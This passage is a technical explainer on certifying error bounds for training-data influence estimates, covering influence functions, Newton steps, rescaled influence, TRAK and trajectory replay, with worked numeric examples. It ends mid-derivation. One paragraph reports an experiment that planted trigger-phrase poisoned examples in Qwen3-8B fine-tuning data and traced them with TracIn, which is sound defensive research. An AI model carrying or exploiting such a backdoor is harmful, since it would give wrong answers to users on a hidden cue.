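# Certifying estimates of training-data influence without retraining the model

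## What an influence estimate claims and what a certificate would add

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Its central quantity is influence, the change in a chosen model output that would follow if the developer removed one or more training examples and trained the model again. Retraining a large model for every example of interest is far too expensive, so researchers estimate influence from gradients, which describe how a model responds to small changes. These estimates are widely used, but it is less settled whether any of them can come with a guaranteed limit on its error.

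Suppose a company deploys a model that answers questions about medicines, the model gives a wrong dose, and an auditor finds the same wrong dose on a web page in the training data. The auditor wants to know whether that page changed the model's answer, and by how much. An estimation method returns a number, say 0.02. Before acting on it, the auditor needs to know what quantity the number is meant to approximate and how far off it could be.

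### Training in outline

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers written $\theta$. The loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$; for a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each saying how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the training program picks a small batch of examples at each step $t$, averages their gradients into $g_t$, and moves the parameters a short way downhill:

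$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the parameters move at step $t$. The sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots, \theta_T$ is the run's trajectory. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that the developer saves during training.

Most developers of modern models use AdamW instead of plain SGD. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares. At each step, it divides the first average by the square root of the second and moves the parameter by the result times the learning rate. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Because an example's gradient stays in the averages after the step that used it, the example also directly affects later updates.

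If an example had been missing, the parameters after that step would be slightly different, and so would every later gradient. Accounting for this also requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how gradients change when parameters move. For a model with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody writes it out, and much of the engineering in this field goes into working without the full matrix.

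### What "influence" can refer to

The textbook definition is leave-one-out retraining. Train on the full dataset $D$, train again on $D$ without $z$, and compare some measured output $m$:

$$I(z) = m\big(\theta(D \setminus z)\big) - m\big(\theta(D)\big)$$

A positive value means that removal raises the output. (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the difference the other way round, and sign conventions vary enough across the literature to deserve a check every time.)

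The formula makes sense only if the dataset determines the model, which it does not in practice because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a training run as one draw from a distribution over models. Retraining without the web page would therefore mix the effect of removing it with random variation between runs. According to *f-INE* (2025), a paper on influence under training randomness, losses on particular test points vary significantly between runs on the same data, and influence scores built on those losses vary with them.

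One remedy is to retrain many times with the document and many times without it, then compare the two averages. The difference is well defined, but it describes a training recipe rather than any one model. Comparing averages can also miss other effects of removing a document. In a small regression example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain.

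**The run that produced the deployed model.** The auditor is asking about a model that already exists. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the difference precise. Let $f$ be the output after training on some altered dataset, and $\hat f$ a prediction of it. Averaged over training randomness, the squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

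A better method can shrink the term $(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2$ but not the remaining term, which is the variance of training. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variance by fixing the starting parameters, the data order and all other sources of randomness, so that only the data varies.

A narrower version of this target is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, credit the idea to a 2019 paper by Satoshi Hara and colleagues. Suppose the run used example $z^*$ in the update at step $t^*$. Replay the run with the same start, order and settings, leave $z^*$ out of that one update, and call the final parameters $\theta'_{T,z^*}$. For a query $q$, the value is

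$$\mathrm{TSLOO}(z^*; q) = \ell(\theta'_{T,z^*}, q) - \ell(\theta_T, q)$$

If the training run used the web page three times, there are three such values. The effect of leaving the page out all three times is a separate quantity and need not equal their sum.

**Infinitesimal reweighting.** Each training example has a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The derivative of the final output with respect to $w_i$ measures how the output would respond to a very small change in that weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines the metagradient as this derivative taken through the whole training procedure. Classical influence functions are a related derivative, taken at the final model. Multiplying the derivative by $-1$, the change in weight from 1 to 0, predicts how removing the example would change the output.

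That last multiplication is an extrapolation. Even if a program computes the derivative to many decimal places, the prediction can be wrong when the output is not linear between 1 and 0. Sometimes the output is nearly linear. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, reports a close match between predicted and actual changes for logistic regression on handwritten digits. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), by Juhan Bae and colleagues, finds that in neural networks, influence functions match leave-one-out retraining poorly. They do match a different quantity well, which is roughly the response of a model that must stay close to its current state.

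### Right for one target, wrong for another

When two methods disagree about a document, both may be correct, because they may be estimating different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish this case from error. They specify an influence by three choices: the output measured, the change made to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a changed model. If two methods differ in any of these, their disagreement is specification mismatch. Any disagreement between methods that share all three is approximation error in at least one of them.

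To isolate mismatch, they needed almost no approximation error, so they used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 20,000 training examples and a penalty that gives the loss a single lowest point. This let them calculate reference values very accurately. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training examples under different specifications and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

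| Choice varied | Quantities compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Output | loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 82% |
| Output | loss and logit | 0.408 | 57% |
| Change to data | removal and upweighting by $10^{-5}$ | 0.980 | 78% |
| Change to data | removal and upweighting by $10^{-1}$ | 0.771 | 75% |
| Training process | one gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 99% |
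| Training process | one gradient step and re-optimization via the Hessian | 0.043 | 52% |

(The logit is the raw score a model gives to a class before converting scores to probabilities. The hard margin is that score minus the strongest rival's. The soft margin is a strictly increasing function of the negative loss, which is why those rankings coincide.)

The starkest figure, 0.043, shows that an accurate estimate of the effect of one extra gradient step is almost no help in predicting what full re-optimization would do. But the comparison of removal with tiny upweighting may matter more to an auditor who asks whether a document helped or hurt, because the answer depends on the sign. The rankings are nearly identical, at 0.980, but the two quantities differ in sign for more than a fifth of the examples. Adding the same small amount to every score would have this effect, since it would preserve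 the order while changing the sign of scores near zero.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, and agreement between removal and upweighting fell to about zero ($-0.052$ and $0.060$ at two scales). The signs agreed for only 5% and 11% of examples, far below the 50% expected by chance, so one of the reference calculations was probably shifted systematically. These two figures therefore deserve less weight than the logistic regression result, and they don't prove that agreement is generally worse in neural networks.

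The choice of output also matters in realistic models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 5,000 science questions. They had planted 500 poisoned examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. They searched for these examples with TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients over saved checkpoints, and scored the search by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect search. TracIn scored 0.872 when the output was the logit of the answer, 0.481 when it was the loss over the whole response, and 0.104, about the same as random guessing, when it was the loss over the explanation alone. Removing the tenth of examples that TracIn ranked highest using the answer logit, then retraining, cut the rate at which the trigger worked from 80.9% to 5.3%.

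"The model's answer" in the auditor's question is still too vague. An estimate of influence on the answer means little until the auditor chooses a number to represent that answer, such as the margin of the wrong dose over its nearest rival. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls the separation of target from approximation a major methodological lesson of recent work in this field. A guarantee requires this separation because error can only be measured against a defined target.

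### Rankings without sizes

Most published evidence on accuracy concerns rankings. The usual measure is Spearman correlation. Rank the predicted values, rank the true values, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. With $n$ items and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It runs from $-1$ for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Here are four invented documents and two invented estimators:

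| Document | True influence | Estimator X | Estimator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| D | −0.20 | −0.020 | −0.20 |

Estimator X is too small by a factor of ten on every document, yet its Spearman correlation is 1. Estimator Y is never off by more than 0.01, but it swaps the ranks of B and C, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and its correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. X is better for choosing which documents to inspect first, but it is useless for measuring how much influence each document has, and its correlation does not reveal this. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) states that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves rank correlation unchanged.

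Real estimators behave somewhat like X. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted effects of removing groups correlated well with the actual effects, even where absolute and relative errors were large. According to their theory, this correlation need not hold in general. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, compared predictions with refitted logistic models on image, text and audio data and found that influence function estimates were typically too small.

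The standard benchmark, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), has the same limitation. Researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the influence scores to predict the model's output on a query, and they retrain on the subset, ideally with several random seeds, to find the actual average output. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over queries.

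Retraining noise makes a low score hard to interpret. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured $\lambda$, the variance between retrainings on the same subset divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. Its median over queries was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two small language models. With $R$ seeds per subset, noise divides the Pearson correlation by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$. At $\lambda = 3.43$, even a perfect predictor of the average output would have a correlation of about 0.77 using five seeds per subset and 0.48 using one.

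An LDS also measures accuracy only for the target that the retraining represents. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on arithmetic and scored blocks of training text over windows of 100 steps. When they removed blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. When they scored the same blocks under other seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between rankings were only $-0.01$ to 0.09, so scores that were highly accurate for one run gave almost no information about another.

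### What makes a bound a certificate

A certificate for an estimate $\hat I$ has four parts: a stated target $I$, a number $B$, a list of assumptions that someone can check, and a proof that whenever the assumptions hold,

$$|\hat I - I| \le B$$

A certificate has to name its target, or its inequality has no content. Its assumptions also have to be checkable, because otherwise the guarantee may not apply to the model in question. The assumption that the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single bowl shape, is easy to verify for logistic regression and false for a neural network. A cap on how fast the Hessian changes might well hold for a neural network, but someone still has to establish a value for it over every point that the altered run could visit.

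The theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins shows how much depends on the target. Under explicit assumptions, they prove an explicit bound on the gap between their estimate and a Newton step, a single correction computed with the Hessian of the remaining data. They rely on earlier theory and on experiments for the gap between the Newton step and actual retraining. That is sensible for their purpose, but an auditor could not quote the bound as a limit on the error against retraining.

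An error proxy is a computable quantity that tends to rise and fall with the true error. Deng and colleagues derive one that needs no retraining, and in four tests on small digit classifiers its Spearman correlation with the size of the true error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. The proxy is useful for picking out the examples whose estimates look least trustworthy, but it does not supply $B$, because its formula gives the scale of the error at each step and leaves the constants unspecified. The tests don't determine those constants either, since rank correlations would be the same if every true error were ten times larger.

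Validation on sample retrainings checks influence estimates against models that were actually retrained, but it yields only a statistical finding about the subsets and queries in the sample. The web page with the wrong dose may be unlike them, and auditors tend to ask about just such rare, odd documents. Retraining is also expensive. Vary and colleagues can reproduce a standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings, a real saving for small models, but even a handful of full retrainings may be impractical for a large deployed model.

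A developer can use cryptographic methods such as interactive proofs to give a proof of correct computation, which establishes that the developer ran the stated formula on the stated data. This guards against a dishonest or careless developer, but the proof is still valid if the formula gives 0.02 and the true influence is 0.2. An outside auditor would therefore also want an error bound, to guard against a bad approximation.

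Finally, a certificate can be sound but too loose to use. If the estimate is 0.02 and the bound is 0.05, the true influence lies between $-0.03$ and 0.07, so the auditor cannot tell whether removing the page would raise or lower the output. Certifying the sign requires a bound below 0.02, and certifying that the true influence is within a factor of two of the estimate requires a bound of 0.01 or less. Certifying that one document has more influence than another requires the gap between their estimates to exceed the sum of their bounds.

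Loose bounds can still support a negative finding. Suppose the output is a margin, the wrong dose's score minus the highest score among the other answers. Suppose also that the margin is 0.5 in the deployed model, which always gives the highest-scoring answer. Removing the page can lower the margin by at most 0.03, so the wrong dose would still score highest. The auditor could then guarantee that this page alone did not decide the answer, but could not say whether it raised or lowered the margin.

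## Error bounds for estimates made from the final model

An auditor may have the deployed model's final weights and training data but no record of the training steps. The standard estimate in this case is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. For models with convex losses, the auditor can now compute a guaranteed error bound for a closely related estimate, the Newton step. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, for reasons visible in the derivation.

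### From the optimality condition to the estimate

Give each training example a weight $w_i$, and let $\theta(w)$ be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum:

$$\sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta(w)) = 0$$

Now differentiate with respect to the weight of one example $z_j$, at the point where every weight is 1. Write $\hat\theta$ for the trained parameters, $g_j$ for the gradient of $\ell_j$ at $\hat\theta$, and $H$ for the Hessian of the total loss there:

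$$g_j + H\,\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_j} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_j} = -H^{-1} g_j$$

Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the parameters should change by about $H^{-1} g_j$. For a measured output $m$, the estimated influence is

$$\hat I(z_j) = \nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_j$$

and the estimate for a group is the sum over its members.

This derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, since otherwise the weights on the examples would not determine $\theta(w)$. It also assumes that training has converged to that minimum, that $H$ is invertible, and that the removal is small enough for linear extrapolation from weight 1 to weight 0 to be accurate. An auditor can check convergence by computing the gradient, and can often establish a unique minimum from the form of the loss. Whether the removal is small enough is harder to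 judge without retraining, and the error bounds for convex models mostly address this question.

In an invented example, the model predicts $y = \theta x$, the loss is half the squared error, and the data $(x, y)$ are $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(2,7)$. The last point raises the fitted $\hat\theta$ to $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 20/10 = 2$. The Hessian is $\sum x^2 = 10$, and the gradient of the last point's loss is $-2 \times (7-4) = -6$.

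A Newton step uses the same gradients but replaces $H$ with $H_T$, the Hessian of the examples that remain after removing a group $T$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{NS}} = \hat\theta + H_T^{-1} \sum_{j \in T} g_j$$

| Removed | Influence function | Newton step | Exact retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,7)$ | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| $(2,2)$ | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| both | −0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For $(2,7)$, the influence function divides by 10, which still includes the removed point's contribution of 4. The Newton step divides by 6, the total without that contribution. It is exact for any quadratic loss, including this one, because the Hessian of a quadratic is the same everywhere. However, it takes more computation because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each group, while the influence function reuses the same one.

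### A computable bound for one Newton step

When the loss is convex but not quadratic, the Hessian changes as the parameters move, so the Newton step has an error too. Older theorems bound this error by assuming the curvature of the loss stays above a floor for all possible parameters. Logistic regression violates this assumption because its curvature shrinks towards zero as the parameters grow. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ restores a floor, but the older bounds then scale with $1/\lambda^3$, which is large because $\lambda$ is usually tiny. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, calculate that with a penalty chosen for good predictions, the older bounds grow in proportion to the number of training examples, even under favourable assumptions.

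Their own theorem needs conditions only near the Newton step. In its simplest form, let $H(\theta)$ be the Hessian of the retained loss (the loss on the examples that remain), and let $s = \theta_{\mathrm{NS}} - \hat\theta$. There are three conditions:

- Within distance $r$ of $\theta_{\mathrm{NS}}$, every eigenvalue of $H(\theta)$ is at least $1/C_{\mathrm{op}}$.
- At every point on the segment from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta_{\mathrm{NS}}$, $\|(H(\theta) - H(\hat\theta))\,s\| \le C_h$.
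- The product $C_h C_{\mathrm{op}}$ is smaller than $r$.

Then the retained loss has a local minimum within $C_h C_{\mathrm{op}}$ of $\theta_{\mathrm{NS}}$. If the retained loss is convex, that minimum is the retrained model.

If the Hessian were constant, the Newton step would bring the gradient of the retained loss to zero. Because the Hessian changes along the step, a gradient of size at most $C_h$ remains. The slope in any direction away from $\theta_{\mathrm{NS}}$ rises by at least $1/C_{\mathrm{op}}$ per unit of distance, so the loss is increasing beyond distance $C_h C_{\mathrm{op}}$. The lowest point in the ball is therefore within that distance of $\theta_{\mathrm{NS}}$.

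A logistic model that gives every example the same probability of being positive, $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, illustrates the theorem. With ten positive and ten negative examples, $\hat\theta = 0$. If we remove one positive example, exact retraining gives $\ln(9/10) = -0.10536$, the influence function gives $-0.5/5 = -0.1$, and the Newton step gives $-0.5/4.75 = -0.10526$.

We can bound the Newton step's error without retraining. The retained Hessian falls from 4.75 to 4.737 along the step, so $C_h \approx 0.0131 \times 0.1053 \approx 0.0014$. For $r = 0.001$, the Hessian is at least 4.736 within the radius, so $C_{\mathrm{op}} \approx 0.211$. The product is about 0.0003, which is smaller than $r$, so the theorem applies and the retrained parameter lies within 0.0003 of $-0.10526$. The actual error is 0.0001.

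This bound is a certificate for the Newton step. The auditor can also get a certificate for the influence function by computing the gap between the two estimates (0.0053) and adding 0.0003, which gives an error bound of 0.0056.

With many features, the check takes more work but is still feasible for logistic regression. An example with features $x$ and predicted probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to the Hessian. Within a ball of radius $r$, the score $\theta^\top x$ can move by at most $r\|x\|$, which gives a lower bound on each $p(1-p)$ and, by summing over examples, on the whole Hessian. The auditor needs all the retained examples to compute this bound. The theorem bounds a distance between parameters. For an output that is linear in the parameters, such as a logit, multiplying that distance by the norm of the output's gradient bounds the error in influence. This bound may be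 loose because it allows for a parameter error in the worst direction.

To find out how the errors grow, Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ features drawn from a Gaussian distribution, when a developer removes $k$ examples and both $k$ and $d$ are far below $\sqrt n$. Their upper and lower bounds match up to constants and logarithmic factors, with high probability over the training data:

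| Distance in parameters | Random group of $k$ (average) | Worst group of $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2 + kd)/n^2$ |
| Influence function to Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2 + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

For a single example, the Newton step is more accurate by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. This advantage vanishes when $k$ is close to $d$, and for worst-case groups it does not return for larger $k$. Matching lower bounds show that no better proof could give a much smaller bound.

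These rates, however, apply to a regime where the ordinary influence function is already accurate. Removing one example moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt d/n$, so the relative error is about $d/n$ for the influence function and $\sqrt d/n$ for the Newton step. With a million examples and 100 features, these errors are one part in 10,000 and one part in 100,000, ignoring constants. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar rates outside the regime, and one of their simulations tests a case there, with 65,536 examples and 512 features, so $d$ is twice $\sqrt n$. The Newton step was still substantially more accurate, especially for larger removals.

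### Why ordinary influence functions come out too small

The error of 40% in the least-squares example has a name. The leverage of an example is its share of the total curvature in the directions that concern it. For a logistic model,

$$h_j = p_j(1-p_j)\, x_j^\top H^{-1} x_j$$

and in the least-squares case it is $x_j^2/H = 4/10$. For generalized linear models, a family that includes both, Rubinstein and Hopkins obtain the Newton step for a single example by dividing the influence function by $1-h_j$. In the example, $-0.6/0.6 = -1$. They call the result a rescaled influence function, and they estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the rescaled values of its members.

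Since $h_j$ lies between 0 and 1, the correction always enlarges the estimate. Without a penalty, the leverages sum to $d$, so their average is $d/n$, which is negligible when there are many more examples than parameters. When there are half as many parameters as examples, the typical influence function estimate is only about half as large as the Newton step. Rankings are often preserved because, when most examples have similar leverage, the influence function shrinks their estimates by about the same factor. If leverage varies, the order can also be wrong. On a task of telling cats from dogs, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the relation between influence function estimates and true effects was not monotone.

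Their tests on logistic models included a dog-and-fish dataset with 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data in random, clustered and deliberately influential groups, then refitted the model. Rescaling improved the predictions. In scatter plots of predicted against actual effects, the rescaled predictions mostly fall along the diagonal, close to those of the Newton step. A stronger penalty on the parameters made the two methods' estimates more similar, as the leverage formula predicts. In another test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set, and the rescaled estimate of its effect on that image was much more accurate than the unrescaled one. Accuracy was imperfect on the audio data and on some reduced versions of a film-review dataset.

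Rescaling is less accurate for groups of points. When both $(2,2)$ and $(2,7)$ are removed from the least-squares example, the rescaled estimate is $0.67 - 1.00 = -0.33$, but the true value is $-1$. Each correction accounts for losing one point's curvature, but not for losing both at once. In the newer paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins also multiply the sum by $n/(n-k)$, which gives $-0.67$ here. They prove that for random groups, under the same Gaussian assumptions as before, this second correction brings the estimate within about $kd/n^2$ of the Newton step.

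The theorem for rescaled influence functions makes the limit precise. It applies only when

$$k \le \frac{1}{2\,\delta\, C_R}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest overlap between the curvature contributions of two different examples, and $C_R$ is $1/(1-h)$ for the example with the highest leverage. In the least-squares example $\delta = 0.4$ and $C_R = 1.67$, so $k$ could be at most 0.75 and the theorem covers no group at all. Random examples in high dimension overlap very little, so there the condition allows large groups. Copies of one web page are different. They overlap completely, which makes $\delta$ at least as large as their leverage, and an auditor who finds one page with a wrong dose will often find copies of it. For such a group it is safer to compute the Newton step directly.

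### TRAK: large errors, partly correct rankings

For a neural network with millions of parameters, even one inverse Hessian is out of reach. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets around this in three steps:

1. **Linearization** replaces the network with its tangent at the final parameters, so that each example's gradient $\nabla f(x_j; \hat\theta)$ serves as its features in a linear model.
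2. **Random projection** compresses those features from $d$ numbers to a much smaller number $s$.
3. **Approximate leave-one-out** applies a single-example Newton step to the compressed linear model, including the division by one minus leverage. (The original authors drop that division in practice because it made little difference.)

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, work out the size of the error from each step. They compare two extreme cases: the query is itself one of the training examples, or it is independent of all of them. With $b$ for the norm of the true parameter vector, and leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, they find:

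| Quantity | Query is the training example | Query is independent |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
| Error from linearization | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
| Error from approximate leave-one-out | $b^2/n^{3/2}$ | $b/n^{3/2}$ |
| Size of the TRAK score | $(b^2/n)\,(s/d)$ | $(b/n)\sqrt{s/d}$ |

The relative error from the leave-one-out step falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so it is negligible for large $n$. The error from linearization is of the same order as the influence itself, so more data does not make it relatively smaller, and a correct bound on it would be as wide as the influence the auditor wants to know.

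Rankings can partly survive the error because $b$ is large. Influence is about $b$ times as large in the related case as in the independent case, and an error proportional to each preserves that ratio. Projection reduces the ratio, because it shrinks related scores by $s/d$ and unrelated ones only by $\sqrt{s/d}$. Related scores still stand out if $s$ is much larger than $d/b^2$. If $10^8$ parameters are compressed to $10^4$ numbers, $b$ must be well above 100, which nobody can check on a real network because its "true" parameters can't be observed.

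In a simulation with 200 parameters and three classes, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of related influences by the 95th percentile of unrelated ones. A ratio above 1 means that the two groups barely overlap.

| Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After linearization | 1.49 |
| After approximate leave-one-out | 1.49 |
| TRAK, $s = 0.75d$ | 1.42 |
| TRAK, $s = 0.5d$ | 1.11 |
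| TRAK, $s = 0.25d$ | 0.89 |
| TRAK, $s = 0.1d$ | 0.42 |

Linearization made the related influences 60 to 80% too large, and projection with $s = 0.5d$ then shrank them below their true values. Halving $s$ once more roughly halved them. An auditor should therefore not read the size of a TRAK score as an amount of influence, because it depends on the choice of $s$, which has nothing to do with the training data.

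On this account, TRAK can separate strongly related examples from unrelated ones, but it does not reliably order the examples within either group. Tong and colleagues saw qualitatively similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 photographs, but their main theorems assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples and that the curvature near the final model is well behaved. Many of the networks people use TRAK on have more parameters than examples, and the analysis of that case is only preliminary.

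### Intervals that certify stability

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, attach intervals to influence estimates and describe the intervals as certified. They consider every data distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the actual training data, and ask how far the influence estimate could move if the data came from one of those instead. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. They compute the interval as the original estimate plus or minus $\epsilon L$, where $L$ is a sensitivity constant.

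For convex models, this does relate to retraining. As an example's weight falls gradually from 1 to 0, the total effect on the output is, up to a scaling constant, an average of the influence functions computed along the way. Each reweighted dataset is close to the original, so if $\epsilon$ is large enough to include them all, the full range of influence functions contains the removal effect. Li and colleagues state a coverage theorem for this when $\epsilon$ is at least the diameter of the data space divided by $n$. The theorem assumes that terms of order $\epsilon^2$ are negligible but does not bound them. Their algorithm also estimates $L$ from pairs of training points, so it can miss a larger value elsewhere. An auditor would have to bound both the neglected terms and the error in $L$ before treating the interval as a certificate of error against retraining.

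For neural networks, the interval surrounds a TRAK score and is no longer tied to the result of retraining. The score is $\phi_{\mathrm{test}}^\top Q^{-1} \phi_j$, where $\phi$ is an example's gradient features and $Q$ is their covariance with a small penalty added. In directions where the training data hardly vary, $Q^{-1}$ is very large, so a small change in the data can change the score a lot. On features from ResNet-18, an image classifier, the largest eigenvalue of $Q$ was 270,000 times the smallest, and with Euclidean distance the intervals were too wide to certify the order of any pair of examples. Li and colleagues then used $Q^{-1}$ to measure distance relative to the data's spread. The sensitivity constant fell by a factor of 76, and 68.7% of pairs had intervals that did not overlap.

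The comparison of 68.7% with 0% somewhat overstates the advantage of the new distance, because the same radius $\epsilon$ permits different shifts under the two distances. The experiment also trained only the network's final linear layer, which has 5,130 parameters, so it is far from a test of a fully trained deep network.

But the larger problem for an auditor is that the interval only bounds how far a TRAK score can move when the data shift. It doesn't bound the difference between that score and the effect of retraining, which Tong and colleagues found can be as large as the effect itself. Stability alone can't certify an influence estimate, since an estimator that returned zero for every document would be perfectly stable.

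The sensitivity constant grows with the query's self-influence, $\phi_{\mathrm{test}}^\top Q^{-1}\phi_{\mathrm{test}}$, a version of leverage that can be very large when a query is unlike the training data. The algorithm caps this value at twice the largest self-influence in the training set. For queries above the cap, the interval is narrower than the formula requires, so the stated guarantee does not hold, although Li and colleagues call the cap conservative.

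Self-influence is also useful for finding errors in data. When Li and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels, the 20% of training examples with the highest self-influence contained 94.1% of the corrupted ones. This result also suggests that suspicious examples tend to have high leverage, which is where ordinary influence functions fall furthest short.

### What fails in deep networks

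A deep network can violate every assumption in the derivation. Its loss has many minima, so the weights on the examples do not determine the final parameters. Training often stops before the gradient reaches zero. The Hessian may have zero or negative eigenvalues, so practitioners add a damping term $\lambda I$ before inverting it, which changes the quantity they are estimating. Leaving out an example may lead training to a different minimum, which derivatives at the current one cannot predict.

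Only part of the Newton-step theorem still holds. If the retained loss curves upward near the Newton step, the theorem guarantees a local minimum close by, but Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that it does not guarantee that a training algorithm would find that minimum. The bound would therefore apply to some possible model trained without the web page, but not necessarily to the one the developer would get by retraining.

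Experiments did not show this at first. The close match that Koh and Liang reported in 2017 was for logistic regression, where the assumptions hold. In 2020, as Li and colleagues recount, Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi showed that influence functions in deep networks are sensitive to training settings and to the method used to approximate the Hessian. Yet the estimates are often useful in practice, which is puzzling if their derivation is invalid.

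Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify influence functions without requiring a convex loss. They consider the whole distribution of possible models and prove that, under certain assumptions and after long enough training, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation, which carries a derivative through every training step. They also derive influence functions by assuming that trained weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which settings with lower loss are exponentially more probable. Both results make it reasonable to compute influence functions for a network, but neither gives the auditor a value for $B$. A limit for long training does not by itself bound the error after a given number of steps, and a result about the distribution of models does not determine what would have happened in the one run that produced the deployed model.

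An auditor with only the final weights can instead choose a target that those weights do determine. Start two copies of the model from $\hat\theta$, train one a little further on all the data and the other on the data without the example, keep everything else the same, and compare their outputs. If $\hat\theta$ is a minimum and the loss is roughly quadratic around it, then after $M$ full-data gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$, the parameters of the two copies differ by

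$$\eta \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} (I - \eta H_T)^j g$$

where $g$ is the removed example's gradient. With one step this is $\eta g$, so the estimated influence is just a product of two gradients. With many steps, a small enough learning rate and positive curvature, the sum approaches $H_T^{-1}g$, the Newton step. In the least-squares example with $\eta = 0.05$, removing $(2,7)$ changes the parameter by $-0.3$ after one step, $-0.83$ after five, and $-1$ in the limit. The amount of further training is part of the definition, and the auditor has to fix it before asking for an error bound.

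A practical advantage of this target is that a developer can measure it directly by running the two copies for a few hundred steps. For a convex model trained to convergence, the measured difference approaches the effect of full retraining. For a deep network it can fall far short, because both copies start from weights that were already trained on the example. A model that memorized the wrong dose may keep repeating it long after the web page is removed from the training data, whereas a model that never saw the page might not give that dose at all. A small difference between the copies is therefore weak evidence that the page was harmless.

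## How influence is traced through a training run

If the developer kept a record of the training run, an auditor no longer has to assume that training reached a minimum. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out makes sense for any run, converged or not. The auditor can estimate it by following one small disturbance from the step that used the example to the end of training. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived the first estimate of this kind and introduced the name SGD-influence. (They gave the name to the true difference between the two runs. Later papers mostly use it for the estimate.)

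### Following one removed example

Suppose the run used $z^*$ at step $t^*$, in a batch of $b$ examples. Without it, that update loses one term, and the parameters end up slightly elsewhere:

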